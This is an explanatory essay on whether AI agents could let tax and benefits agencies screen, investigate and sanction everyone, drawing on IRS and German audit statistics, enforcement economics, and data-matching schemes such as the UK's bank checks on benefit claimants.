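# AI Agents and the Enforcement of Administrative Rules Against Everyone

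## How states enforce rules without checking everyone

Administrative enforcement is action by a government agency, usually without a prior court hearing, to make people follow tax, benefits or regulatory rules. The agency might send a tax bill, stop a benefit, impose a fine or withdraw a licence. Nearly all enforcement is selective. The agency examines or sanctions only some of those who may have broken a rule, either because it lacks staff or because it prefers to leave the rest alone. AI agents are AI systems that can carry out tasks with many steps, such as working through a case file. They may make examinations cheap enough for an agency to examine everybody. That would be a big change, because agencies now examine very few people.

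### One return, from filing to penalty

Suppose an employee in the United States earned $60,000 in 2021 and filed a tax return in spring 2022. Computers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, first check the arithmetic, before the IRS pays any refund. They also compare the return with reports from others, such as the employer's wage statement and the bank's statement of interest. This is data matching, which means comparing records about the same person or firm from different sources to find discrepancies. If the interest is missing from the return, the IRS writes to the taxpayer about it. If everything agrees, the IRS will very probably check no further. It accepts most returns as filed, according to *Compliance presence*, its web summary of enforcement statistics.

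A few returns go further, to an examination, which most people call an audit. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) reports that about 23.1 million returns for 2021 showed an income from $50,000 to just under $75,000. By September 2025 the agency had examined, or was still examining, 34,900 of them, about one in 660. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS did 91% of the examinations in this income band by mail, so they rarely involve a visit. The examiner asks for documents, reads the reply, and either leaves the tax alone or recommends a change. About one in ten of the completed examinations of these 2021 returns ended with no change. The IRS can add a penalty to any extra tax, and a taxpayer who disagrees can appeal.

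The IRS generally has three years from the date a return was due to assess more tax, or six if the taxpayer understated income by a quarter or more. There is no limit for a fraudulent return. For an honest return for 2021, the limit expired in the spring of 2025, most likely without anyone at the IRS having read the return.

### How small the examined share is

The IRS examined 0.3% of individual returns for 2021, or roughly one in 316, down from just under 0.6% for 2015. The agency also publishes a multi-year average, which fell from 0.44% for 2013 through 2021 (IRS, 2024) to 0.36% for 2015 through 2023. The 2021 rate is the better one to use because the newer average includes two years of returns that examiners can still select for examination.

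It will probably fall further, because the IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* cites the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, for that figure and for a 30% drop in new audits of individuals over one year. Taxgirl (2026) gives rounded TIGTA counts by income group that imply a drop closer to 21%.

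In 2024, German tax offices completed audits of 147,168 of the 8.8 million businesses they could lawfully have audited, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025).

| Who | Period | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| US individual returns, all | Tax year 2021 | 0.3% |
| US individual returns, income $50,000 to under $75,000 | Tax year 2021 | 0.15% |
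| US individual returns, income $10 million or more | Tax year 2021 | 6.6% |
| German businesses, all | Audits completed in 2024 | 1.7% |
| German businesses, smallest size class | Audits completed in 2024 | 0.7% |
| German businesses, largest size class | Audits completed in 2024 | 29.6% |

The two countries' audit rates are not directly comparable, because the IRS counts returns and the German government counts businesses, and one German audit can cover several years of returns. But audit rates vary with size in both countries. At the 2024 pace, a large German business can expect an audit every three or four years, and one of the smallest about once in 150 years.

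German officials see more ordinary income tax returns than these rates suggest. In 2024, only 16.7% of income tax assessments went through with no human involvement, up from 12.9% two years earlier. An official was involved in the rest, though that can mean just clearing a single flagged entry rather than conducting an audit.

Reviews of benefit claims are also rare, at least for the earned income tax credit, a payment that low-paid workers claim on their tax returns. Some 32 million returns for 2021 included it, and the IRS examined 0.7% of them because of the claim. That is still more than four times the rate for the employee on $60,000. These examinations, almost all of which the IRS now does by mail, made up about 45% of all completed examinations of individual returns for that year.

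Inspections of premises are also rare. The tax office's nearest equivalent of a workplace inspection is the unannounced visit. According to the Deutscher Bundestag document, German tax offices made 58,952 such visits in 2024 to check on value added tax and 19,080 to check cash registers. Even if no business was visited twice, fewer than nine in every thousand businesses received a visit. The visits are meant to clear up questions quickly, and officials who find grounds for an audit can, under certain conditions, begin one immediately.

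### Three stages, and three meanings of "everyone"

Automating enforcement can mean automating different kinds of work, which are easy to confuse. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides the process into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers everything used to detect a possible offence, from a witness's report to a speed camera, and ends once there is reason to think someone may have broken the law. Analysis means working out who did it and whether they are guilty. It includes any trial and ends with a verdict and a sentence. Action means carrying out that sentence or delivering the ticket.

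Their example is the red-light camera. The camera photographs a car that enters the junction after the light has turned red (surveillance), a computer looks up the number plate to find the registered owner (analysis), and a machine prints the fine and posts it (action). No person has to take part. They also describe how automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next. An agency that detects far more possible offences needs a way to analyse them all. If it then establishes far more violations than it can act on, it must either automate the penalties or visibly ignore offences it knows about.

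Hartzog and colleagues write mostly about crime, but their scheme also fits administrative work with one adjustment. Surveillance becomes screening, a first check that flags possible violations without establishing them. A tax office does this mostly with information that employers, banks and taxpayers send in. Analysis becomes investigation, in which someone gathers evidence, questions the person concerned and weighs the answers. Hartzog and colleagues place the verdict at the end of analysis, but in administrative work it makes more sense to put it in the last stage, together with the sanction. They separate the two because a court gives the verdict and others carry out the sentence, whereas a tax or benefits agency usually finds the violation and sets the amount due itself, often in one letter. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection*,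 the tax lawyer Byrnes (2026) divides the work in nearly the same way, into selection, investigation and decision. He warns against building one undifferentiated enforcement system, because each stage has its own legal authority, standard of evidence and consequences for the taxpayer.

Full-population enforcement means examining every person or firm subject to a rule, and the three stages give it three quite different meanings.

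An agency can screen everyone. The IRS already checks the arithmetic on every tax return and compares returns with much of what employers and banks report. It received 4.5 billion reports from third parties in fiscal year 2025. People whose records all agree never notice the check, but the agency must hold a great deal of information about them to do it.

To investigate everyone for 2021, the IRS would have needed about 316 times as many examinations as it opened. Every honest person would have had to find documents and answer letters, and some would have answered badly or not at all.

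Sanctioning every violation does not follow from the other two. A tax office could investigate every return, find every mistake, and still send only a warning for the small ones. Conversely, a camera at one junction can lead to a fine for every driver who runs that light, while drivers who run the light at the next junction are not fined.

Much of the disagreement about automated enforcement comes from confusing screening, investigation and sanctions. Privacy concerns begin with screening, the burden on honest people comes mostly from investigation, and leniency is lost at the sanctions stage. Hartzog and colleagues want agencies to deliberately keep some inefficiency in the process, partly to preserve that leniency. The main argument for automated enforcement is that selective enforcement treats equally guilty people differently. Universal screening does little to solve this if officials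 still choose which flagged people to pursue.

### How agencies choose cases now

Agencies cannot investigate everyone, so a person or a system has to choose which cases to examine. Berlin's tax administration described its method in an answer to the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Since 2025, Berlin tax offices have chosen from a fixed list when recording the reason for a scheduled business audit. Some reasons name a line of business (cash trades, hire cars, influencers). Others show that an auditor picked the case from the risk management system or without its help, or that the audit follows an earlier one or a notice from another office. The list also includes random selection and "other".

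Most of these reasons are versions of four general methods, which agencies mix in different proportions.

Risk scoring ranks cases by how likely an examination is to find something. The simplest version is a fixed rule, such as flagging any refund above a certain size when a supporting document is missing. A statistical model learns from past audits which features went with large corrections and scores new returns on those features. Other models look for unusual returns. Byrnes describes one that the IRS uses on corporate returns, which estimates how the lines of a return normally relate to one another and assigns a higher risk the further a company departs from that pattern. Staff then review the returns it flags. TIGTA found that the IRS did not yet have adequate ways to show that some of its models worked better in practice than its older methods.

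Complaints and tips alert agencies to violations that no record would reveal. They work best when a violation hurts a specific person who knows about it, such as a worker whose employer withholds wages. They work badly for undeclared cash jobs that suit both the worker and the employer.

Random samples are an agency's only good way to learn the base rate, the share of the checked population that has broken the rule, even if they look wasteful because most of the people in them have probably done little wrong. The IRS changed the tax in about 87% of its completed examinations of individual returns for 2021, but it picked most of those cases because it expected to find something, so the figure doesn't show how many Americans file incorrect returns. A model that learns only from such cases has the same problem, because it has no examples of violations that nobody thought to look for.

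All of these methods involve officials' judgement. An auditor can follow a hunch, and a manager can decide that influencers deserve a closer look this year. Even with a risk score, someone has to decide how far down the ranking to check.

### What an AI agent adds to a risk score

Tax offices were using AI to choose cases well before agents arrived. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with the ten the agency had reported in August 2022. Two of them date to 2008. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists help with audit selection among the purposes and notes that 61% of the uses were still in development.

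An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, such as searching records, reading replies and drafting a decision. A risk-scoring model does only one step. Suppose that the employee on $60,000 also earned $8,000 from freelance work and left it off the return. A risk model scores the return, perhaps with reasons, and the score moves it up a queue. If no examiner is free before the time limit, nothing else happens. An agent could retrieve the client's report of the payment, check how the taxpayer treated similar income in earlier years, and write to ask about the missing income. It could then read the reply and receipts, allow the expenses that the receipts support, recalculate the tax and draft an assessment for an official to approve.

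Byrnes similarly would not let an AI agent issue an assessment or a penalty by itself. He describes agentic AI as software that can gather records, reconcile transactions, list issues and route the case for review, and he expects tax offices to move from scoring to this kind of case preparation.

Risk scores and agents reduce the work at different stages. A risk score helps an office choose which cases to examine, which is valuable because examiners are scarce. An agent does the examiner's work. If agents become cheap and reliable enough, an office has much less need to rank its cases, because it can open all of them. The backlog then moves to whoever has to approve the decisions.

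## What decides how many cases an agency pursues

An agency that only wants to raise money should pursue a case if pR > c, where p is the chance of success, R is the amount it would recover and c is the cost of the case. This means R must exceed c/p. At a 10% chance of success, a case that costs $1,000 is worth pursuing only if it would recover more than $10,000. If the cost falls to $5, that threshold falls to $50.

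Consider again the employee on $60,000 who left $8,000 of freelance income off the return, but suppose the client never reported the payment. The missing tax might be $2,500 and the chance of proving it 10%, so the expected recovery is $250. The office should leave this return alone if an examination costs $1,000, but should write the letter if it costs $5.

Real agencies also have fixed budgets, which can run out long before the cases worth pursuing do. In *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1974, first published in 1972), the legal scholar Richard Posner worked out how such an agency should divide its money among cases. His agency values each case at its public benefit times the chance of winning, which depends on how much both sides spend. In his example, it has $50 for 20 small cases worth $10 each and five large ones worth $40 each. Each group is worth $200 in total, but the small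 cases are easier to win, as is likely where the law is well settled. The agency does best by spending $1.66 on each small case and $3.36 on each large one, so two-thirds of its money goes to the small ones. It expects to win 87% of the small cases and only 43% of the large ones. Posner therefore argues that a perfectly rational agency might concentrate on minor cases, which critics often call a waste of agencies' time.

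AI can change both p and c. Better prediction can reduce the number of people an agency examines. In Paraguay, according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a customs algorithm appears to raise the share of inspected shipments that turn out to be fraudulent from 18% to 73%, while cutting full inspections by around 70%. Cheaper examinations increase the number of people examined, because cases that used to cost more than they brought in become profitable.

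The p in the rule has to be the chance of collecting the money, which can be much lower than the chance that a flag is right. In one Indian state, machine-learning models accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent deductions, but the International Growth Centre reports that tax collections did not rise significantly. The models' predictions only roughly matched what the law let officials act on, and the audit teams lacked the resources to follow up. AI agents might help with the shortage of staff, but they would not fix the mismatch with the law.

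### Why most people pay

A taxpayer can do a similar sum. Let T be the tax she could evade and k the penalty as a multiple of that tax. Here p is the detection probability, the chance that the agency finds a given violation and acts on it. If nobody notices, she keeps T. If the tax office catches her, she pays T after all, plus a penalty of kT. Her expected gain from evading is

(1 − p)T − pkT,

which is positive whenever p < 1/(1 + k).

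The US penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the underpaid tax, so k is 0.75 and the threshold is about 57%. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, would cheat if the probability of detection were any lower. If that probability were equal to the IRS's examination rate of one in 316, the penalty would have to be 315 times the tax to make cheating unprofitable.

Most people are not risk-neutral, and in 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer who dislikes risk. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, starts from their model. Risk aversion makes people evade smaller amounts, but it hardly affects whether they evade at all, because hiding the first dollar puts so little at stake. The condition for hiding that dollar is still p < 1/(1 + k), so the simple model predicts that almost everybody will cheat a little. The review also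 covers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain why some people don't cheat at all.

A large experiment in Denmark suggests that the main mistake is to use the audit rate as the detection probability. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, and others said that half of the people in the recipient's group would be.

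The audits showed that people had evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the tax authority, but on 37% of the income that no one else had reported. Third parties had reported about 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was roughly 2%.

An employee who understates her wages contradicts a record that the tax office already holds. The probability of detecting the lie is close to one, even if no auditor looks at her return. For cash from private customers, the probability may be close to zero. Once the detection probability can differ between lines of the same return, the simple model predicts much of what the auditors found. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay mainly because they are unable to cheat, and much less because they are unwilling.

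That conclusion seems right for wages but is less complete for self-reported income, because people still declared about 63% of it when they could probably have got away with declaring less. Conscience, habit or an exaggerated fear of audits must account for some of that. The true share may be lower, since even a thorough audit will miss some cash income that left no record.

The experiment also showed that people respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. Those who had been audited reported substantially more of this kind of income the following year. The letters also increased reporting, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

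### Penalties designed for rare detection

If catching people is expensive, a state can catch fewer of them and punish those few more severely. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, put this trade-off into a formula. He wanted to find the enforcement policy that minimises the total loss to society from offences:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, p is the probability of conviction and f is the size of the punishment. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and the public pays for the guards. For a fine, b is about zero, because the government receives what the offender loses.

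Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the expected punishment, which is the probability of being punished (p) times the fine (f). A certain fine of $100 deters them as much as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine, but the rare fine costs the state much less to administer. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that the state should detect almost no offenses and impose enormous fines.

There are several reasons to stop well short of that. Fines cannot exceed what people own. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), George Stigler adds that punishments for minor offences have to leave room for harsher ones for serious offences, since a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

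*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) surveys the large literature that followed. Its basic result is that if the probability of detection, p, is fixed and offenders are risk-neutral, the fine should be the harm, h, divided by p, so that the expected fine equals the harm. Stigler would add the costs of enforcement to the harm before dividing.

Under the same formula, a fine becomes too high if detection improves and the fine stays the same. Suppose a violation does $50 of harm and the agency catches 1% of violators. The formula gives a fine of $5,000.

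| Detection probability | Matching fine | Expected fine if the fine stays at $5,000 | Expected fine as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $50 | 1 |
| 10% | $500 | $500 | 10 |
| 50% | $100 | $2,500 | 50 |
| 90% | $56 | $4,500 | 90 |

When the penalty is 90 times the harm, people will spend far more to avoid a violation than the harm it would cause. A café might give up its outdoor tables rather than risk putting one slightly over the permitted line. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, who has analysed when an agency should drop a case partway through, weighs the useful activity that continuing would discourage against the harm it would deter.

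Becker listed "computer control" among the advances that make it cheaper to catch and convict offenders. He showed that such improvements lower the best level of punishment and may or may not raise the best probability of detection. He suggested that the first effect might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved.

Fines need not all fall by a factor of 90 when detection becomes common, because legislatures have seldom set them to offset a low chance of detection. Stigler listed the maximum penalties in US economic statutes and found little logic in them. For example, a barge operator who gave an illegal rebate on freight could face a fine ten times as large as a trucker's. The 75% penalty for tax fraud was clearly not set to make up for the rarity of audits. At a detection probability of 90%, a penalty of just over 11% would deter a risk-neutral evader, so 75% would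 be about seven times what deterrence requires. The fines that most need cutting are flat amounts for small violations, which legislators made large because so few violators would pay them.

An agency often cannot make these cuts itself, and constitutional limits on fines would reduce only some of the excess, so the legislature has to act. Stigler gives a reason to doubt that it will do so promptly. Sometimes the public does not want a law fully enforced, and the easiest way to arrange that is to keep the agency short of money. Legislators can adjust a budget every year much more easily than they can amend a statute. If a case costs $1,000, cutting the budget by $1 million removes a thousand cases. At $5 a case, the agency could restore them for $5,000. Legislators who had relied on small budgets to soften a harsh law would then have to amend it.

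### Why revenue is not the same as social gain

The rule pR > c includes only the agency's money. Suppose an agent sends ten letters that cost $5 each. One recipient owes $60 and pays it, and the other nine owe nothing. The agency spends $50 and collects $60, a gain of $10.

But the $60 has only moved from a taxpayer to the treasury. If each of the ten recipients spent an hour worth $20 finding documents, they have lost another $200 between them. Society has used $250 of resources to transfer $60.

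The letters could still be worth sending, because they may deter other people from evading. Money in the treasury may also be worth more than money in an evader's pocket, because the government would otherwise have to raise it through taxes that discourage work. In regulation the benefit can be more direct. An inspector who gets a restaurant to repair its refrigerator, for example, prevents illness without collecting any money. But these benefits are different from the $60, so an agency that maximises the money it collects will not necessarily maximise any of them.

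Stigler saw it as a basic defect in how governments organise enforcement that agencies do not fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate. He argued that the cost of enforcement should include reimbursing people whom the state charges and then clears. In the example, paying $20 to each of the nine people who owed nothing would add $180 to the agency's bill, and the letters would lose money. The average cost of a case would rise from $5 to $23, and the smallest case worth pursuing from $50 to $230.

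The burden on the people examined matters more as enforcement gets cheaper. When an examination costs the agency $1,000, its budget limits how many it can conduct, so most people are spared pointless questions. At $5, nearly all of the cost falls on those who have to answer, and that cost never appears in the agency's accounts.

The money enforcement brings in can also understate what it is worth. Stigler's example is the US Secret Service, which estimated that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal year 1967. The agency probably spent around half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeiting. That was several times the public's losses, but there would presumably have been far more counterfeit money without the Secret Service. Stigler's test was whether one more dollar spent on enforcement, net of fines, would reduce the losses by at least a dollar.

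### What audits bring in

Researchers now have good estimates of both the direct revenue from tax audits and their later effects. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts and staff time logs to calculate the costs and returns of in-person audits for tax years 2010 to 2014. On average, each dollar spent on audits directly brought in $2.17, but the return varied widely between income groups.

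| Taxpayer's income | Cost of an average audit | Direct revenue per $1, average audit | Direct revenue per $1, additional audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

Additional audits bring in more per dollar mainly because some costs, about 27% of the total, would stay the same if the IRS did more audits. Boning and colleagues estimated the revenue from additional audits by studying a period in which the audit rate fell by 40%. If the IRS had followed the rule pR > c, it would have dropped its least productive audits first, and the revenue from each remaining hour of work should have risen, but it stayed about the same. The IRS instructs staff in its guidelines to keep a balanced mix of audits. That is sensible if the agency has goals other than revenue, but it means that expected recovery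 alone does not explain which cases the IRS pursues.

The later effects are larger than the direct ones. Boning and colleagues compared people whom the IRS had audited at random for a research programme with similar people it had not audited. The audited group paid more tax for at least 14 years afterwards, and the present value of the extra payments was 3.2 times what the audits themselves had raised. Studies in other countries, including the Danish experiment, had found later effects of 20% to 35% of the initial revenue per year, but over shorter periods.

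Including these later payments, a dollar spent on auditing someone in the bottom half of the income distribution brings in about $5, and a dollar spent on the top tenth brings in more than $12. Roughly three-quarters of the money comes from what people do after the audit. An earlier US study had found no such benefit among the top fifth of earners. Boning and colleagues reran that analysis and found that the result came from treating an ordinary drift back towards average as an effect of the audit. There were too few random audits of the top 1% to measure the effect precisely for that group.

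Boning and colleagues also estimate how much audits reduce people's welfare for each dollar they raise. They take what taxpayers would pay to avoid an audit, including the burden of going through it, and divide that by the net revenue the audit raises. They find that audits reduce welfare less per dollar than other ways of raising revenue. This is a strong argument for the IRS to do more audits, especially of people with high incomes.

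It is a much weaker argument for auditing everyone. The expansion Boning and colleagues consider would only return audit rates to their 2010 level. The IRS already tries to pick the people most likely to owe more tax, so most of those universal audits would add would owe little or nothing more. If everybody expected an audit every year, many would also report more from the start. Each audit would then find less, so a fall in the money audits bring in could mean that deterrence was working.

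The estimates also leave out audits by mail, like the one the employee on $60,000 might face, which are narrower and have a different cost structure. An in-person audit of someone in the bottom half takes an examiner 28 hours on average and costs $5,218, of which $1,020 is wages for those hours. The rest goes on management, benefits, buildings, technology and paid hours that staff spend on other work. An AI agent that did all of the examiner's work for free would therefore cut the cost by only about a fifth, unless the IRS also shrank the organisation that supports the examiner.

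## Records checks that already cover everyone

An in-person audit costs the IRS thousands of dollars, but a computer can compare a tax return with a bank's report for almost nothing. Where a second record like the bank's exists, governments have screened everyone for decades without AI agents. But they investigate far fewer people than they flag, and many important rules have no second record to check against.

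### How two records become a notice

Suppose the employee on $60,000 also earned $900 of bank interest in 2021 and left it off the return. The IRS can find the omission by comparing the return with the bank's report. The bank has no reason to hide the interest it paid, so its report is a good check on the return. The National Taxpayers Union's *The Growth of Third-Party Tax Reporting to the Internal Revenue Service* puts the number of such reports at thirteen per person in 2024, up from four in 1995.

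The IRS then has to confirm that both records are about the same person, mainly by using the taxpayer's Social Security number. According to Guttman and Shropshire, the IRS first checks that the name and number on each report belong together. Sometimes it has to replace the number, for example because the payer gave an employer's number instead of a person's.

Matching records is much less reliable without a shared number. Under a 2025 agreement, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent the IRS names and addresses and asked for address information on more than 1.2 million people. The IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that inconsistent formatting in ICE's data had led to questionable matches, including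 some on incomplete addresses that the automated process labelled as valid.

Once the records are linked, the computer subtracts one from the other. If r is the interest that banks reported, x is the interest on the return and t is a tolerance for small differences, it flags the return when

r − x > t.

A check with a $10 tolerance flags the employee's missing $900 but not a rounding error. If the tolerance were $1,000, the employee would not be flagged, and anyone else who learned the figure could avoid a flag by leaving out slightly less than that. The IRS's *Document Matching, Analysis & Case Selection* (2025), a section of its staff manual, sorts discrepancies by the range of tax at stake, but the public version blacks out the ranges, presumably to prevent this.

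Each discrepancy creates a case, which the software labels with the main issue and with features such as whether the taxpayer has had this kind of discrepancy before. The software then compares the case with similar ones from earlier years to estimate how much extra tax the IRS would end up assessing. If the IRS selects the case, it usually sends the taxpayer a letter proposing a change to the tax, and the taxpayer can agree or explain the discrepancy.

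Under IRS rules, such a letter is not an examination, so the audit rates given earlier exclude these cases. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 matching cases, nearly twice its 497,621 audits. The matching cases produced $5.9 billion in additional assessments, or about $6,000 each. The audits averaged about $54,000 in recommended additional tax.

### What the IRS does with its flags

The IRS flags many more returns than it pursues. In about 2015, TIGTA reported that more than 20 million individual returns had discrepancies each year. If the number is still similar, the IRS now closes roughly one case for every 20 returns it flags.

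IRS planners decide how many cases each matching programme will handle, and three times a year analysts select enough cases to fill the quota. They generally take the cases with the highest estimated assessments, but they must also consider repeat offenders, coverage of different groups of taxpayers, the burden on people who receive letters, and the reliability of the data. Analysts therefore use the discrepancy as another risk score when choosing cases.

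*IRS Computerized Document Matching Program* gives figures from the 1990s for each step from flag to adjustment. It comes from TRAC, a research centre that collects federal enforcement data.

| Fiscal year | Returns flagged | Returns staff reviewed | Taxpayers contacted | Tax adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 11.3 million | 4.2 million | 2.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 1995 | 12.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.9 million | 0.7 million |
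| 1997 | 11.9 million | 3.1 million | 2.2 million | 1.8 million |

Between 1991 and 1995 the number of flagged returns rose slightly, while the number of adjustments fell by two-thirds. The chance that a return with a mismatch would be adjusted fell from about 18% to about 5%. The probability of detection can therefore fall sharply even when the matching works as well as before.

The same figures show that a mismatch does not prove a violation. In 1997, staff dropped about 30% of the reviewed returns without contacting the taxpayer, who might, for instance, have reported the income on a different line. Of the taxpayers they did contact, 80% had an adjustment. Overall, 57% of the reviewed returns led to an adjustment, and the IRS had not chosen those returns at random.

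A staff shortage explains why the IRS leaves so many flagged cases alone, but not how it chooses them. TIGTA (2017) looked at 137,272 discrepancies in employers' wage reporting for 2013, of which the IRS had worked on 23,184. The rest involved more than $7 billion of potential tax, and the 23,184 largest of them accounted for more than $6.8 billion. If the IRS had worked on those instead, it could have pursued nearly all the money it left alone without taking on more cases. The real gain would have been smaller, because very large discrepancies are probably more likely than others to come from typing errors.

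More reporting can simply increase the number of cases that an agency doesn't pursue. TIGTA examined nine companies that arrange gig work, such as driving or deliveries, and found 264,346 cases in which workers might have underreported their payments for 2012 to 2015. The annual number more than tripled, and the IRS never selected many of them for follow-up.

Third-party reports can also reveal people who filed no return at all. In its Automated Substitute for Return Program, the IRS builds a return for some of these people from what employers and banks have reported, and assesses the tax. Guttman and Shropshire write that in 2015 the program handled over 600,000 such cases and assessed $2.7 billion with 93 staff years of work, or about 6,500 cases and $29 million per staff year. In fiscal year 2025 it closed 592,773 cases, for nearly $2.9 billion. This is already close to fully automated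 enforcement, at least for people whose income is all on record.

Even so, the IRS does not reach all the non-filers it knows about. For 2017, TIGTA found 103,991 individuals and 325,060 businesses that had received payments by card or through payment networks, had filed no return, and were not among the cases the IRS selected. The businesses had received $203 billion in gross income. Much of it may have gone on costs, but the IRS could not know without a return. The IRS had also failed to identify another 62,087 individuals as non-filers. The IRS also makes the opposite mistake when its records are out of date. TIGTA (2026) found that it had sent non-filer notices to 4,748 taxpayers who had already filed.

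Matching brought in $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). The IRS projects that taxpayers who filed on time understated their tax for 2022 by $539 billion, so matching recovers less than 1% of a sum that size in a year. This understates the effect of matching, because most people who know that the bank reports their interest declare it to begin with. Some of the missing $539 billion must be in mismatches that the IRS never followed up. But in the Danish audits described earlier, no third party had reported nearly nine-tenths of the income that was evaded. If the United States is similar, following up every mismatch would still miss most of the money.

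### Bank checks on benefit claimants

Britain is now building a check of this kind for benefits. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, is generally not available to anyone with savings above £16,000, and savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has mostly had to rely on what claimants tell it about their savings. It gets some bank data from the tax office, but only once a year and often too late. DWP's *Third Party Data Gathering* (2023), which assessed an earlier version of the check, estimated that wrongly declared savings led to £894 million in Universal Credit overpayments in 2022–23, 16% of all overpayments of that benefit.

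The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the DWP order banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits. Unlike in the American procedure, the DWP may not give the bank any names. Under its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department sends the bank a set of criteria. The bank searches for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, adds any other accounts the same person holds there, and checks whether they meet the criteria. These might include a combined balance above £16,000 or signs that the claimant has been abroad for longer than the rules allow. The bank returns the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the accounts met the criteria. It may not send information about individual transactions. The DWP then looks for the account holder in its own database.

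Two trials before the Act give some idea of what these checks will produce. In summer 2022, a bank searched 713,000 accounts that received one of the three benefits. About 60,000 of them (8%) appeared to break the savings limit, with an average balance of £50,000, and about 3,000 appeared to break the rules on time abroad. Those cases were not followed up, but the DWP did follow up cases in an earlier trial, in 2017. Of 176 savings cases, 58% led to a result such as a correction, a penalty or a prosecution, as did 66% of 58 cases about time abroad. The bank had reported these accounts as suspicious, so the success rate for an ordinary search will probably be lower.

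The bank presumably knew its customers' balances, but 42% of the savings cases still came to nothing. Sullivan's *Benefits and banks*, an article for welfare advisers from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), gives several possible explanations in which the balance is correct and the claimant has broken no rule. The account might belong to a landlord who receives a tenant's rent directly from the DWP, or to someone who manages the claimant's money. The claimant may be holding money in trust for another person. The rules also disregard some kinds of savings, and they don't treat wages or benefits as savings until the period they cover has ended.

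The DWP cannot suspend a benefit or change an award because of a flag alone. It must first consider the other information it holds, and the Code rules out automatic decisions based only on the bank's data. But Sullivan points out that the Act does not oblige the DWP to ask the claimant first. A claimant can appeal against a decision on entitlement but not against a suspension. People the DWP flags and then clears may never learn that they were flagged.

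The roll-out has only just started. In a written answer of 2 November 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP confirmed that it had issued the first notice. It is starting with a small number of institutions and eventually expects to cover nearly everyone on the three benefits. It refused to name the bank or the date, saying fraudsters could use operational details to avoid the check, so outsiders also can't yet tell how many flags it pursues. The 2023 assessment had allowed five years to reach full scale. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025), a minister estimated the savings at around £950 million over the forecast period.

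Each bank can search only its own customers' accounts, so the check can miss people who split their savings between banks. Someone with £10,000 in each of two banks has £20,000 in total but does not exceed the limit at either. A lower threshold would catch this person, but it would also flag many people with modest savings who have declared them properly. According to Parallel Parliament, Joshua Reddaway of the public spending watchdog told the same parliamentary committee that the government expected some claimants to split their savings but did not know how many.

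### Invoices, fields and swimming pools

The American and British checks use records that banks and employers would keep anyway. A government can also order people to create a record, or create one itself.

Electronic invoicing for value added tax (VAT) is an example of the first approach. A business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases. Suppose a furniture maker buys wood from a timber merchant for €10,000 plus €2,000 of VAT, and deducts the €2,000. The merchant should have declared the same €2,000 as tax on the sale. With paper invoices, an auditor would have to visit both firms to compare their records. Some countries, such as Italy and Chile, require businesses to send their invoices through the tax authority's systems, so a computer can compare every deduction with the matching sale.

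This works because the buyer wants the invoice and the seller might prefer that it didn't exist. It fails where that conflict of interest is missing. Private customers cannot deduct VAT, so a shop can leave cash sales to them off the books without creating a mismatch. Two businesses can also invent a sale together, as India's ghost firms did with their customers, and if both report it, their records match. A tax office then has to look for other signs, such as a supplier that never pays the tax it declares.

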